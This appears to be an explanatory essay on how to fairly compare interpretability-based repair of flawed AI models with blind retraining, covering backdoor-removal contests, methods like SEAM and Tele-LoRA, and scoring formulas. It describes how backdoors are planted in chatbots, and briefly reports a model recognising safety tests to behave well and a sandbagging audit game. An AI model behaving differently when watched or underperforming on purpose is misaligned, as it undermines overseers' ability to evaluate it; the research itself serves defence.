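# Fair budgets when interpretability-based model repair is compared with blind retraining

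## What the two sides do and what has to be equal

Model repair means removing a flaw from a trained AI model without building a new model from scratch. The flaw may be a shortcut the model learned from a quirk of its training data, or a hidden behaviour that someone planted deliberately. In interpretability-based repair, engineers inspect the model's internals to find the cause of the flaw, then make a fix aimed at that cause. In blind retraining, they train the model further to remove the flaw, without inspecting its internals.

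In the autumn of 2026, researchers published several experiments that bear on whether interpretability-based repair or blind retraining works better. Their results are hard to compare because the experiments differ in the budget each side had and in what each side was told about the flaw.

### One flaw, two repairs

Suppose a shop's refund chatbot behaves well, except that it approves any request containing the words "per the March memo". Somebody planted this behaviour by slipping a few hundred such conversations into the training data. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

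The chatbot is a long series of calculations that use stored numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results the chatbot computes for a particular input are called activations.

A team that looks inside could run the chatbot on pairs of messages that differ only in the phrase, and compare the activations. It might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether some property (here, the phrase) is present. Or it might train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one recognisable thing. If one entry is active for the phrase and little else, the team can take the corresponding direction u in the space of activations and remove it from a weight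 matrix W by replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ), where u has length one and I is the identity matrix. This removes the effect that the part of the activations along u has through W, and leaves the effect of the rest unchanged.

The retraining team collects conversations with correct answers and fine-tunes the chatbot on them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A program repeatedly measures the model's error on the new examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A variant called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns only an addition to it, AB, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This team doesn't try to locate the backdoor, which may well survive if none of the conversations contains the phrase.

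### Two meanings of "blind"

Many papers use "blind" to mean that nobody told the investigators what was wrong. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has "Blind Diagnosis" in its subtitle, although its AI agent reads the weights freely. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), a language model likewise audited networks "blind", although the weights were most of the information it had.

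Other papers use "blind" to mean that nobody examines the failure. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts targeted repair with "blind optimization", which is change without diagnosis. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), "blind resampling" means that a code-writing model makes a fresh attempt without seeing its failed program. That experiment also offers some evidence that examining a failure is not always worth the resources it takes. In models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fresh attempts used the fewest resources and succeeded most often, and showing the model its own failed program lowered the pass rate by six to seven percentage points. At 7 billion parameters, no method was clearly better.

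From here on, a side is "blind" if it does not inspect the model's internals and "uninformed" if it has not been told what the flaw is. A side can be one without the other. For example, a team that knows the trigger phrase but retrains without inspecting the internals is blind but not uninformed.

### The dispute behind the comparison

The comparison matters because researchers disagree about whether interpretability is worth the effort. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against trying to reverse-engineer a network into parts whose function a person can state. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that any account short enough for a person to understand has to leave out the edge cases, which is often where the risks are. They also cite a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model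 that took months to find components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another of their examples, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They still favour one kind of work on internals, representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. A repair made that way could count as interpretability-based in the sense used here.

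Some of the sceptics' evidence comes from people who defend interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases where the field led to better models, but concedes that it has no comparable success in safety. Potts's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as is publicly known, analysis of the model's internals played no part. The case shows that a repair without interpretability was good enough, but not whether an interpretability-based repair would have been better, since nobody is known to have tried one on the same flaw with the same resources.

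Supporters of pragmatic interpretability accept that test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest method, judging it by results on a concrete task, and trying something more elaborate only when simple methods have failed. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised safety tests and behaved impeccably in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction computed from a single contrasting pair of prompts from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method. Nanda's team adds that fine-tuning or better data often suffices, but that realistic training data for this particular flaw are very difficult to construct. If that is right, the case for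 using interpretability is strongest where examples of the failure are scarce.

Supporters of ambitious interpretability want to understand networks completely, and they expect the benefits to come later. Someone who knows why a fix works is more likely to predict when it will stop working, and the knowledge may carry over to future models that differ from today's. On this view, scoring a repaired model once, on inputs much like those used for the repair, misses the main benefit. The objection is fair, and organisers can answer it by also scoring repairs on unfamiliar inputs, on new tasks and after further training.

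### Four budgets

A fair comparison of the two kinds of repair must give both sides the same compute, working time, failure examples and knowledge of what was planted. A difference in any one of these can decide the result.

Compute is the easiest to count. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026), which is not a repair study, tested a substitute for part of a network that needs less computation than the original part. One control got about 26% of the computation used to adapt the substitute. The substitute beat that control on familiar data for at least four of five starting models at each of the longer training budgets. It lost all 40 comparisons against controls with matched data or matched computation. *Where RL Breaks* (2026), a repair experiment, shows a milder effect of unequal compute. Extra training text chosen to target a finished base model's weaknesses added 1.3 points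 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after later training. But it beat control text at the same budget by only 0.6 points, so about half of the apparent benefit of targeting came from training more.

Working time depends on when the clock starts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and allowed 160 person-hours for one phase and 80 for the next. The clock started when the team received the models, so time spent preparing methods beforehand didn't count. The team tried sparse autoencoders only after the game had ended. In a repair contest, a rule like this favours whichever side has tools that work on any model. A fine-tuning script usually does, but a sparse autoencoder has to be trained on the particular model, and a short time limit can rule it out before anyone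 learns whether it would have helped.

Failure examples can have a very large effect. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), training a vision-language model on its own past failures raised its success on held-out failures from 10.0% to 82.8%. General-purpose data raised it to 27.0% with the same training recipe and budget. The paper concedes that this test favours failure-driven data, since the held-out failures come from the same distribution and templates. A fair comparison has to control for that advantage, which also affected a study by Nusrat and Nusrat. They planted flaws in 18 small networks that screen radiotherapy requests, and gave a language model the clinical protocol and the weights but no data. The language model repaired 16 of the networks, changing a median of three parameters. Fine-tuning repaired all 18, but it used 200,000 correctly labelled requests, including the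 kind that each network got wrong. As Nusrat and Nusrat put it, fine-tuning was "in effect shown where the flaw lay". The difference in the number of repairs is therefore little evidence of which method is better.

Knowledge of what was planted is the hardest to control, because it can leak unintentionally. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) damaged the weights of a small model and asked an AI agent to repair it. The original weights used a 16-bit number format, but the arithmetic that produced the damage used 32 bits, so only damaged weights had nonzero values in their last sixteen bits. The agent discovered this on its own and raised accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, about the level of the undamaged model. Aluguvelly then rounded away the extra bits, which left the damage in place and changed none of the model's test answers. After that, the agent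 reached no more than 38.8%.

A hint can leak as much information about the fault as a number format can. On six further rounded copies, one sentence of advice from Aluguvelly, who knew the fault, raised the agent's accuracy by 19.7 points, while a placebo sentence raised it by 0.7. Ordinary gradient training on the same examples gained 36.5 points, but the experimenter had supplied the name of the damaged matrix. The 19.7-point and 36.5-point gains therefore reflect both the method and what the experimenter knew.

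Papers also use "budget-matched" for quantities unrelated to effort. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) uses it to mean that the compared interventions change the model's activations by the same amount. This is a sensible control for the strength of an edit, but it doesn't account for the effort spent finding each one.

### What a repair costs

A single sum covers both kinds of repair:

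**total cost = share of tool-building + diagnosis + candidate repairs tried + final fix**

The budget can be measured in processor hours, working hours or money, as long as both sides use the same unit. Tool-building covers anything made before work on the flaw begins, such as a sparse autoencoder or a collection of labelled conversations. Only a share of it counts toward any one repair, because the tool may be reused. How to set that share is a separate question.

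Diagnosis means establishing whether a flaw exists, what it is and where in the model it sits. For the shop's chatbot, it would include every comparison of activations that turned up nothing useful. Both the interpretability side and the retraining side may do some diagnosis and some training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes one called NeFT that finds the neurons worth adjusting by briefly fine-tuning the entire model and checking which ones changed, so its diagnosis includes a training run. Retraining teams do some diagnosis whenever they work out from the model's behaviour which examples to collect.

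Candidate repairs are the part of the budget that papers most easily leave out. A team that tries twenty learning rates and reports the best one has used twenty training runs and had twenty chances to get lucky on its development set, the data it uses to choose among candidates. *EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing models, compares candidates on one set of cases, starting with the least invasive kind of repair permitted. It then freezes the best candidate and tests it on sealed cases that played no part in the choice. This keeps lucky selection from inflating the final score, but the budget should still include the rejected candidates.

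The final edit is often the smallest part of an interpretability-based repair. Replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ) takes almost no computation once somebody knows u, so counting only that edit makes the repair appear to need almost no resources.

### The closest published contest

As of early December 2026, no published comparison appears to match all four budgets, though several match one or two. *LegendBench* (2026) gave equal training budgets to a model fine-tuned on examples picked by diagnosis and one fine-tuned on random examples, and the first improved more. But the diagnosis was based on the model's answers, so neither side examined its internals. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) allowed a language model and automated searches five evaluations each. It stated that claiming the language model makes better choices requires equal limits on what each side observes,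 how many candidates it tries and how many layers it may edit. The automated searches use the same editing tools as the language model, so this is not a comparison with blind retraining.

The closest example of a full comparison comes from particle physics. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, repaired a real flaw in OmniLearned, a model that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. Adding one photon with a thousandth of a jet's momentum should make almost no difference, but in the smallest version of OmniLearned it cut the share of W-boson jets correctly accepted from 80% to 54%. The researchers compared LoRA fine-tuning, an edit guided by sparse autoencoders, and edits by an AI agent that could query the model at most 50 times. All three brought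 the share back to 78% or 79%.

The methods had very unequal allowances. Fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps with a loss function built by hand to target this flaw. It was not really blind, because the researchers located the fault by inspection before choosing which parts of the model to train. The autoencoder edit needed the exact location of the responsible components. The agent did not have the location, but it could request the correct output for any jet. Each agent run cost 9 to 16 US dollars in language-model fees. The remaining error varied by up to a factor of three between runs with the same prompt, so someone relying on this method would want to pay for several runs.

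The experiment also shows how two budgets interact. Agents given a full explanation of the flaw ended with a median error of 0.08, on a scale where the unrepaired model scores 1. Agents given only the correct outputs ended at 0.12, which is not much worse. After ten queries, though, all three fully informed runs had fallen below 0.2 on the practice data, compared with one of the other three. If the organisers had stopped at ten queries, the explanation would have looked far more valuable.

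One experiment provides some evidence on whether targeted fixes generalise better, as the ambitious camp expects. The researchers trained a new component on top of each repaired model to predict jet mass, and measured how far one soft photon shifted its predictions.

| Repair | Flaw remaining, small model | Flaw remaining, large model | Shift in new predictor, small model | Shift in new predictor, large model |
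|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10.6 GeV | 16.4 GeV |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 5.0 GeV | 1.8 GeV |
| Autoencoder edit | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.1 GeV | 6.5 GeV |
| Agent's edit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.1 GeV | 0.4 GeV |

On the small model, both targeted edits carried over to the new task much better than fine-tuning did, even though the autoencoder edit had removed less of the original flaw. On the large model, the autoencoder edit removed less of the flaw than fine-tuning and also carried over less well. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues attribute this to the flaw being spread over more components, of which they edited four. They might have found the rest with a larger diagnosis budget, but the experiment did not vary that budget.

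## Two contests in removing backdoors: TrojAI and Anti-BAD

In the particle-physics experiment, the same researchers found the flaw, designed the repairs and measured the results. In a public contest, the organisers plant the flaws, outsiders repair the models, and the scoring uses models the outsiders have not seen. Two contests have done this for backdoors. TrojAI is a US government programme that published its final report in January 2026, and Anti-BAD is an academic competition that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Neither contest set out to compare interpretability-based repair with blind retraining, but both are useful here because their organisers had to choose limits and scoring rules, and some of those choices affected who did best.

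### The rules of TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. A second phase, from 2022, added their removal, called mitigation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the TrojAI programme's final report, describes how a mitigation round works. NIST trains a set of models, only some of which have a backdoor. An entrant's program receives each model without a label showing whether it has a backdoor, and returns a repaired version. NIST then runs the repaired model on clean inputs and on poisoned inputs, which contain the trigger. The organisers can make the task easier by providing some clean or poisoned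 examples.

In the language-model round of October 2024, entrants had only two models to practise on, one clean and one backdoored, according to NIST's web page for the round, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*. The sealed test, which NIST kept on its own servers, consisted of 21 models "drawn from an identical generating distribution". All of them started from one of two public chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, which NIST fine-tuned on 20,000 instruction prompts. To plant a backdoor, NIST inserted a trigger at a random place in the prompt and paired it with a response of its own choosing. It aimed for attack success rates of 50%, 80% or 95%, give or take 10%. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour.

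An entrant's program had one hour of compute for each sealed model and could not see the test prompts while repairing the model. In terms of the four budgets, entrants were uninformed about the sealed models' triggers and had no failure examples from those models. The hour began when the program received a model, and NIST did not limit what entrants did before then.

### Reading the Fidelity score

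TrojAI scored repairs with a formula called Fidelity, where ASR is the attack success rate:

**Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before**

Suppose the backdoor in the shop's chatbot works on 80% of requests that contain the trigger phrase, and the chatbot answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly. After a repair, these figures fall to 20% and 57%. The repair has removed 60/80, or 0.75, of the attack success rate and kept 57/60, or 0.95, of the accuracy. Fidelity is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. The accuracy term penalises collateral damage, which is the harm a repair does outside the flaw.

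For language models, NIST measured accuracy with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Clean models have no backdoor to remove, so they automatically get full marks on the attack term. They can lose points only if the repair damages them, which greatly affects how the leaderboard should be read.

| Entry | Attack success rate left | MMLU, backdoored models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
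|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Tele-LoRA | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NIST's own example | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The best score was 0.52, but the leading team had solved much less than half of the problem. The leaderboard's separate averages for clean, backdoored and all models are consistent with 9 clean models and 12 backdoored ones. With that split, an entrant who returned all 21 models untouched would have scored 9/21, or 0.43.

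NIST's example entry scored 0.45, barely better than that. NIST does not explain on the round's page how the example works, but the scores suggest that it changes the models very little. Its MMLU results are the highest on the leaderboard. It left the average attack success rate at 0.76, and the three levels that NIST planted would average 0.75 if they were equally common. Beating this example is therefore weak evidence that a method removes backdoors.

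Taking the example's MMLU results as the starting level, we can estimate that Perspecta scored roughly 0.18 on the backdoored models alone and Tele-LoRA roughly 0.24. Perspecta finished first because it did less damage to the clean models. If a quarter of the sealed models had been clean, instead of nine in 21, the same results would have put Tele-LoRA ahead. Some penalty for damaging clean models is sensible, since a defender often doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, but the size of the penalty depends on how many clean models the organisers include.

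The bottom two entries show why the penalty is there, since their MMLU scores are about what random guessing would give. The SBU entry had the lowest attack success rate of all the entries but still scored worse than no repair, because it wrecked the models.

The one-hour compute limit doesn't seem to have constrained the leaders. If the leaderboard's run times are totals for the 21 models, Perspecta took about 15 minutes per model and NIST's example about 13. Only PL-GIFT, at about 54 minutes, came near the limit.

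### SEAM, which retrains without knowing the trigger

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes SEAM, a very pure form of blind retraining that came out of TrojAI. SEAM needs the backdoored model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, but not the trigger or any other models.

SEAM starts from a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. A backdoored model makes few errors on clean examples, so training on them leaves the weights almost where they were, with the backdoor intact. SEAM gets round this by creating large errors on purpose:

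1. Give every clean example a randomly chosen wrong label, and train the model on these. Draw new wrong labels on each pass through the data. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, which for a task with ten classes is 20%.
2. Train the model on clean examples with their correct labels until its accuracy recovers.

After the first step, the model has lost both its ordinary skill and the backdoor. The second step restores the skill, but the backdoor mostly does not return because none of the examples contains the trigger.

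Zhu and colleagues support this with a simplified mathematical model of a neural network. In that model, the amount of forgetting on any input, with or without the trigger, grows with the gap between the new labels and the network's current outputs:

**gap = new label − current output**

The gap is close to zero with correct labels and, for a given set of examples, largest with random wrong labels. The analysis also implies that the recovery step restores behaviour on inputs similar to the recovery examples, which explains why performance on the ordinary task returns. This suggests that a trigger that looks much like ordinary input should be harder to keep forgotten.

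They checked the first part on an image classifier with 92% accuracy and a 99% attack success rate. They trained it for a single pass on 1,000 images without the trigger and varied how many had wrong labels. As the number of wrong labels rose from 100 to 1,000, accuracy and attack success rate both fell almost to zero, with the attack success rate falling slightly faster.

SEAM then did well on backdoored models from five earlier TrojAI rounds, covering image classification and language tasks. It used clean data equal to about 0.1% of each model's original training set, or three to five examples per class for the image models. SEAM averaged around 90% on its authors' own score and took 39 to 49 seconds per model.

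A method called Fine-Pruning averaged between 63% and 73% on the same rounds and took 34 to 44 minutes. With a handful of clean examples, it did clearly worse than the method that did not inspect the network. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that carry little information on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest. It is a crude relative of interpretability-based repair, since it inspects the network to choose what to cut but doesn't identify the backdoor.

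Fine-Pruning did better when examples were plentiful. In tests on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, SEAM used 10% of the training data for its recovery step. Fine-Pruning beat SEAM on all four network designs against one of the two attacks tested, scoring 99% or more where SEAM scored 97% to 99%. The models and backdoors also differed from TrojAI's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more data. Still, it would be unwise to generalise about these methods from a contest that fixed the number of clean examples.

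SEAM's results are all for models that choose from a fixed list of labels. A chatbot has no such list to scramble, so the method would need adapting before a team could use it in the language-model round.

### Repairs that learn from other backdoored models

Other TrojAI teams took a different route and trained a repair tool in advance, on models whose backdoors they knew. Tele-LoRA, the runner-up among language models, is one of these. Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *TeleLoRA*, describe a small network that reads a model's activations on ordinary text and outputs an edit to the model's weights. About 50 texts are often enough. For a weight matrix W, the edited version is

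**W(I + VᵀU)**

where the small network supplies the thin matrices U and V. The direction-removing edit for the shop's chatbot, W(I − uuᵀ), is a special case of this. The difference is in how the direction gets chosen. An interpretability team looks for a direction that corresponds to the trigger, whereas Tele-LoRA produces an edit that resembles ones that worked on other models, and nobody learns what the backdoor was. It inspects the internals, so it isn't blind, but it doesn't find a cause either. It falls between the two kinds of repair that this comparison is about.

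Lin and colleagues trained the small network using eight models, the two that NIST supplied and six public ones, with 1,000 examples per model. Each example contained a question with unwanted text attached, and the answer that a clean model gave to the question alone. The unwanted text was the known trigger if there was one, and otherwise a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

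They also tried plain LoRA fine-tuning of each sealed model on all of these examples, which scored 0.45, against 0.51 for Tele-LoRA. Both methods drew on the same pool of examples, so this is the closest the round came to an equal-data comparison with blind retraining, but it doesn't match compute. The examples also suit the two methods differently because they contained other models' triggers. Tele-LoRA can learn from these what a successful edit looks like, but they don't reveal the behaviour that plain fine-tuning has to remove.

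Activation correction, a method for image classifiers from the same research institute, SRI International, needed far more preparation. It adds a second network that compares the classifier's activations on a new image with those on 300 reference images, then outputs corrected activations. Reese and colleagues report that SRI trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers from a 2022 round. Half of these had backdoors, and SRI used up to 20 clean and 20 poisoned images for each. The sealed test for the image round also contained 288 models, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024).

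| Method | Attack success rate left | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(The final report's text gives 0.94 for activation correction, where its table has 0.97.)

Pruning suppressed the backdoors nearly as well as rejecting suspicious images did, but it scored much lower because it halved the accuracy of models without backdoors. Activation correction was far better on every measure. However, it leaves the flawed weights unchanged and runs an extra network every time someone uses the classifier. TrojAI had separate tracks for methods that change only the weights and for methods free to do anything. A contest about model repair needs the same distinction. Otherwise it compares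 a repaired model with an unrepaired one that always needs an extra network, without counting the compute that network uses.

### What the sealed test and the one-hour limit miss

A sealed test stops entrants from memorising particular triggers, but they can still learn the organisers' recipe if the practice models and the sealed models were both made with it.

Organisers might plant backdoors in a hundred refund chatbots using the same recipe, each time with a short trigger phrase, a few hundred doctored conversations and the same base model. An entrant who trains a repair tool on all hundred would probably do well on the next chatbot made this way, even though its phrase is new. The score would be weak evidence of how the tool handles a backdoor that responds to the customer's tone, or one planted by editing the weights directly. Flaws planted using one recipe form a flaw family, and a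 sealed test from the same distribution measures success within that family.

TrojAI's language-model round fits this description closely. The sealed models had new triggers, but they had the same two base models, fine-tuning procedure and trigger placement as the practice models. Tele-LoRA's training set included versions of both base models. A method like SEAM gains nothing from these similarities, because it uses only the model being repaired and some clean data. A ranking that included both SEAM and Tele-LoRA would therefore favour Tele-LoRA by an amount that nobody has measured. Measuring it requires a test on a held-out flaw family, one that no entrant saw while building a method. The experiment in the next section includes such a test.

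One SRI experiment gives a small hint that learned repairs can be fragile. When SRI replaced the reference images used in activation correction with images from outside the classifiers' own domain, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 97% to about 90%. Only the reference images changed between the two tests, and the backdoors were of the same family.

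Fine-tuning all the sealed models from public originals makes the task even easier. Reese and colleagues note that a backdoor is significantly easier to detect when investigators can compare a model with its source and look for odd changes. For this reason they preferred to train models from scratch, but that was too expensive for language models. The same comparison would help anyone repairing a model. In the extreme case, an entrant could discard the suspect weights and return the public original.

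The one-hour limit has a similar gap. It covers all of SEAM's work, which begins when the model arrives, but not the training of Tele-LoRA's generator on eight models, the training of activation correction on 288, or the work of making those models. Leaving out this earlier work favors tools prepared in advance. A later section considers how much of it to count toward each repair.

Supplying fewer practice models doesn't close the gap. TrojAI cut the number over the years to encourage more general methods, and some rounds supplied only one clean model and one backdoored one. But Lin and colleagues added six models of their own.

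### How TrojAI checked for overfitting

The programme's organisers knew that entrants might tune their methods to the test, and they checked for this in two ways. Both checks applied to detectors (programs that estimate whether a model has a backdoor), not to repairs.

In one check, the organisers compared detectors' scores on three sets of models from the same round. Entrants had the training set. They could not see the test set, but they could submit a detector to be scored on it roughly every 12 hours, so a team could have improved by trial and error. They had no access to the holdout set and received no scores from it. Results from the image round of February 2021 showed some overfitting to the training set. Three consecutive submissions from one team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. The team's next submission did worse on the training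 set and better on the others. But detectors did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the organisers found no sign that teams were extracting information through repeated submissions.

This comparison can't show whether a detector depends on NIST's procedure, because NIST used the same procedure to make all three sets. A detector that had learned that procedure's quirks would score equally well on each.

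The other check addresses that problem. The organisers ran detectors from each of three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Many did much worse than on models from their own round. The December detectors from a team called ARM-UCSD did well on December's models but poorly on those from both other rounds. SRI's February detectors also did poorly on models from the earlier rounds. But the February detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers also did well on August's models and passably on December's, and the team's submissions had become more general with each round.

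These results don't establish that repairs trained on one recipe have the same weakness, though it is reasonable to suspect so. Repairs might depend on the recipe more or less than detectors do, because a repair has to change how the model behaves, while a detector only has to pick up some trace that the recipe leaves behind. Running the same cross-round experiment with Tele-LoRA or activation correction would help answer the question.

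### Anti-BAD

The Anti-Backdoor Challenge, or Anti-BAD, was part of IEEE SaTML 2026, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It had six tasks: two in text generation, two in classification and two in multilingual classification. For each task, entrants received three backdoored language models of the same design. Xu (2025), writing for the organisers in *Call for participants*, said that each model had been poisoned by a different, undisclosed method. The models therefore had a wider range of flaws than those in TrojAI's language-model round.

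Entrants practised on one set of models from November 2025 to January 2026 and then had a week in February to repair new ones. Under the rules in the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they would receive clean and poisoned validation examples during the practice phase, with a program to measure the attack success rate. Unlike TrojAI's entrants, they would therefore have failure examples for every practice task. For the test, they would receive inputs without the correct answers, some of them poisoned. They could search these inputs for a phrase that appeared suspiciously often, whereas TrojAI's entrants had nothing to search. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit* lists only inputs without answers, so what entrants received may have differed from the plan.

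The organisers did not provide a clean reference model, an untampered version to compare with the suspect one. They did provide three models of the same design, each with a different backdoor, which can partly replace it. Their baseline averages the weights of the three models. In the simplest version, this reduces each backdoor's contribution to a third and keeps whatever the models have in common. The method requires neither inspection nor retraining, but someone with a single suspect model could not use it.

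The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* allowed unlimited computing resources during practice and 24 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, at the test. If the limit covers all 18 test models, that comes to 80 minutes each, close to TrojAI's hour. Like TrojAI, the contest did not count the compute used in preparation. It also allowed a lot of trial and error, with up to 270 submissions during practice and 14 at the test.

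The organisers said they expected solutions to emphasise analysis of the model's parameters, and they asked for defences that work without the training data or large-scale retraining (Anti-BAD Challenge, 2025). These rules may reflect the limited resources of ordinary users. Because they leaned away from retraining, a poor result for retraining in this contest would be weak evidence against it.

### One repair, four scores

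The announced score was the model's success rate on clean inputs minus the attack success rate. The published results instead use a geometric mean of ordinary performance and backdoor mitigation. SEAM uses a third formula, also called Fidelity, which subtracts the attack success rate after repair from the accuracy after repair, then divides the result by the original accuracy. The choice of formula matters, as the example of the shop's chatbot shows. The chatbot can be left alone, with 60% accuracy and an 80% attack success rate, repaired as before (57% and 20%), or ruined so that it guesses at random and never shows the backdoor (25% and 0%). For the geometric mean, this comparison assumes that mitigation means one minus the attack success rate.

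| Score | Left alone | Repaired | Ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's Fidelity | 0 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| SEAM's Fidelity | −0.33 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Anti-BAD, as announced | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Anti-BAD, as published | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A reader seeing only "0.62" and "0.71" might conclude that one method was better, when both numbers describe the same repair. For the same reason, SEAM's 90% can't be compared with activation correction's 0.97. All four formulas rank the ruined chatbot above the one left alone. A military user might agree with that ranking, but the shop probably wouldn't. TrojAI limited the problem by including clean models. Ruining a clean model to the same degree would still score about 0.42, but leaving it alone would score 1.

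### What Anti-BAD found

The organisers of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) announced the results on 18 February. The table lists the three leading teams and shows the average of the two classification tasks separately.

| Entry | All tasks, practice | All tasks, test | Classification, practice | Classification, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT | 93.1 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| UNIST | 91.5 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 87.5 |
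| ptrcklv | 90.0 | 86.8 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Clean model | 90.5 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| Weight averaging | 87.4 | 81.2 | 89.1 | 75.5 |

The winning team, AIST_ICT, scored higher than a model that had never had a backdoor. This is possible because the score also measures ordinary performance, which an entrant can improve. On the two text-generation tasks, even simple weight averaging scored higher than the clean model and slightly higher than AIST_ICT. Most of AIST_ICT's lead came from classification.

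The classification results complement TrojAI's cross-round check by showing what happened to repairs when the models changed. Weight averaging trailed the clean model by four points in the practice phase and by more than fourteen on the new models. Judged on the practice models alone, it would have seemed nearly good enough. AIST_ICT's score hardly changed. Part of the general drop has nothing to do with backdoors, because the clean model's score also fell, though by only three points on classification. The new models may have contained backdoors that averaging handles badly. The organisers have not disclosed the poisoning methods, so we can't tell how much they differed between the two phases.

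It is also unclear what AIST_ICT did differently. The rules required the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report, but the organisers published the scores without describing the methods. The most successful repair in either language-model contest could have involved close inspection of the weights, careful fine-tuning, or both.

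## An agent against scripts and fine-tuning on faults it was not told about

TrojAI's sealed test used new triggers but planted them in a familiar way. Li and colleagues went further by also testing repairs on types of flaw that were new to both their AI agent and the methods they compared it with. The agent reads a vision model's weights and activations, works out what is wrong and edits the weights. They compared this interpretability-based repair with ready-made repair scripts and fine-tuning, which is blind retraining.

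The planted flaws imitate not backdoors but mistakes engineers make when moving a working model into a new system. Images may arrive with their colour channels in reverse order, a file converter may store weights in the wrong order, or the software that uses the output may read box coordinates as (y, x) instead of (x, y). The model still runs and gives plausible answers, so people may not notice the mistake for some time.

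### The protocol

The experiment used four public models: the image classifiers ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer), the segmentation model DeepLabV3, which labels every pixel, and the object detector Faster R-CNN. For each case, a separate Claude Opus 5.5 agent received the weights, some images from the new system and a tool for running the model.

The agent could make 50 forward calls. Each call ran the model on up to 200 images, or 500 for the classifiers, and returned its predictions and any activations the agent asked for. Reading the weights did not count as a call. The rules prohibited gradients, iterative fitting to labels, internet access and other copies of the model. They allowed one-step calculations, such as averages and least squares, and let the agent check a candidate edit's score on labelled images. At the end, the agent submitted a verdict on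 whether the model was faulty, a short diagnosis and an edit.

The agent was never told which faults were possible. In the first of eight rounds, it was told that a fault existed, and in later rounds that there might be none, one or several. Of the 183 runs, 162 were on faulty models and 21 were on models with no faults.

Li and colleagues fixed the competing methods before any agent ran:

- A library of repair scripts, which for example tries every order of the colour channels or removes rows of weights that are suspiciously large. A procedure called "try-all" runs every script and every ordered pair of scripts, and keeps whichever does best on labelled images.
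- Entropy minimisation, which adjusts the model until its predictions on unlabelled images become more confident.
- Fine-tuning of the last layer or of all weights, on 500 labelled images for the classifiers and 200 for the other models.

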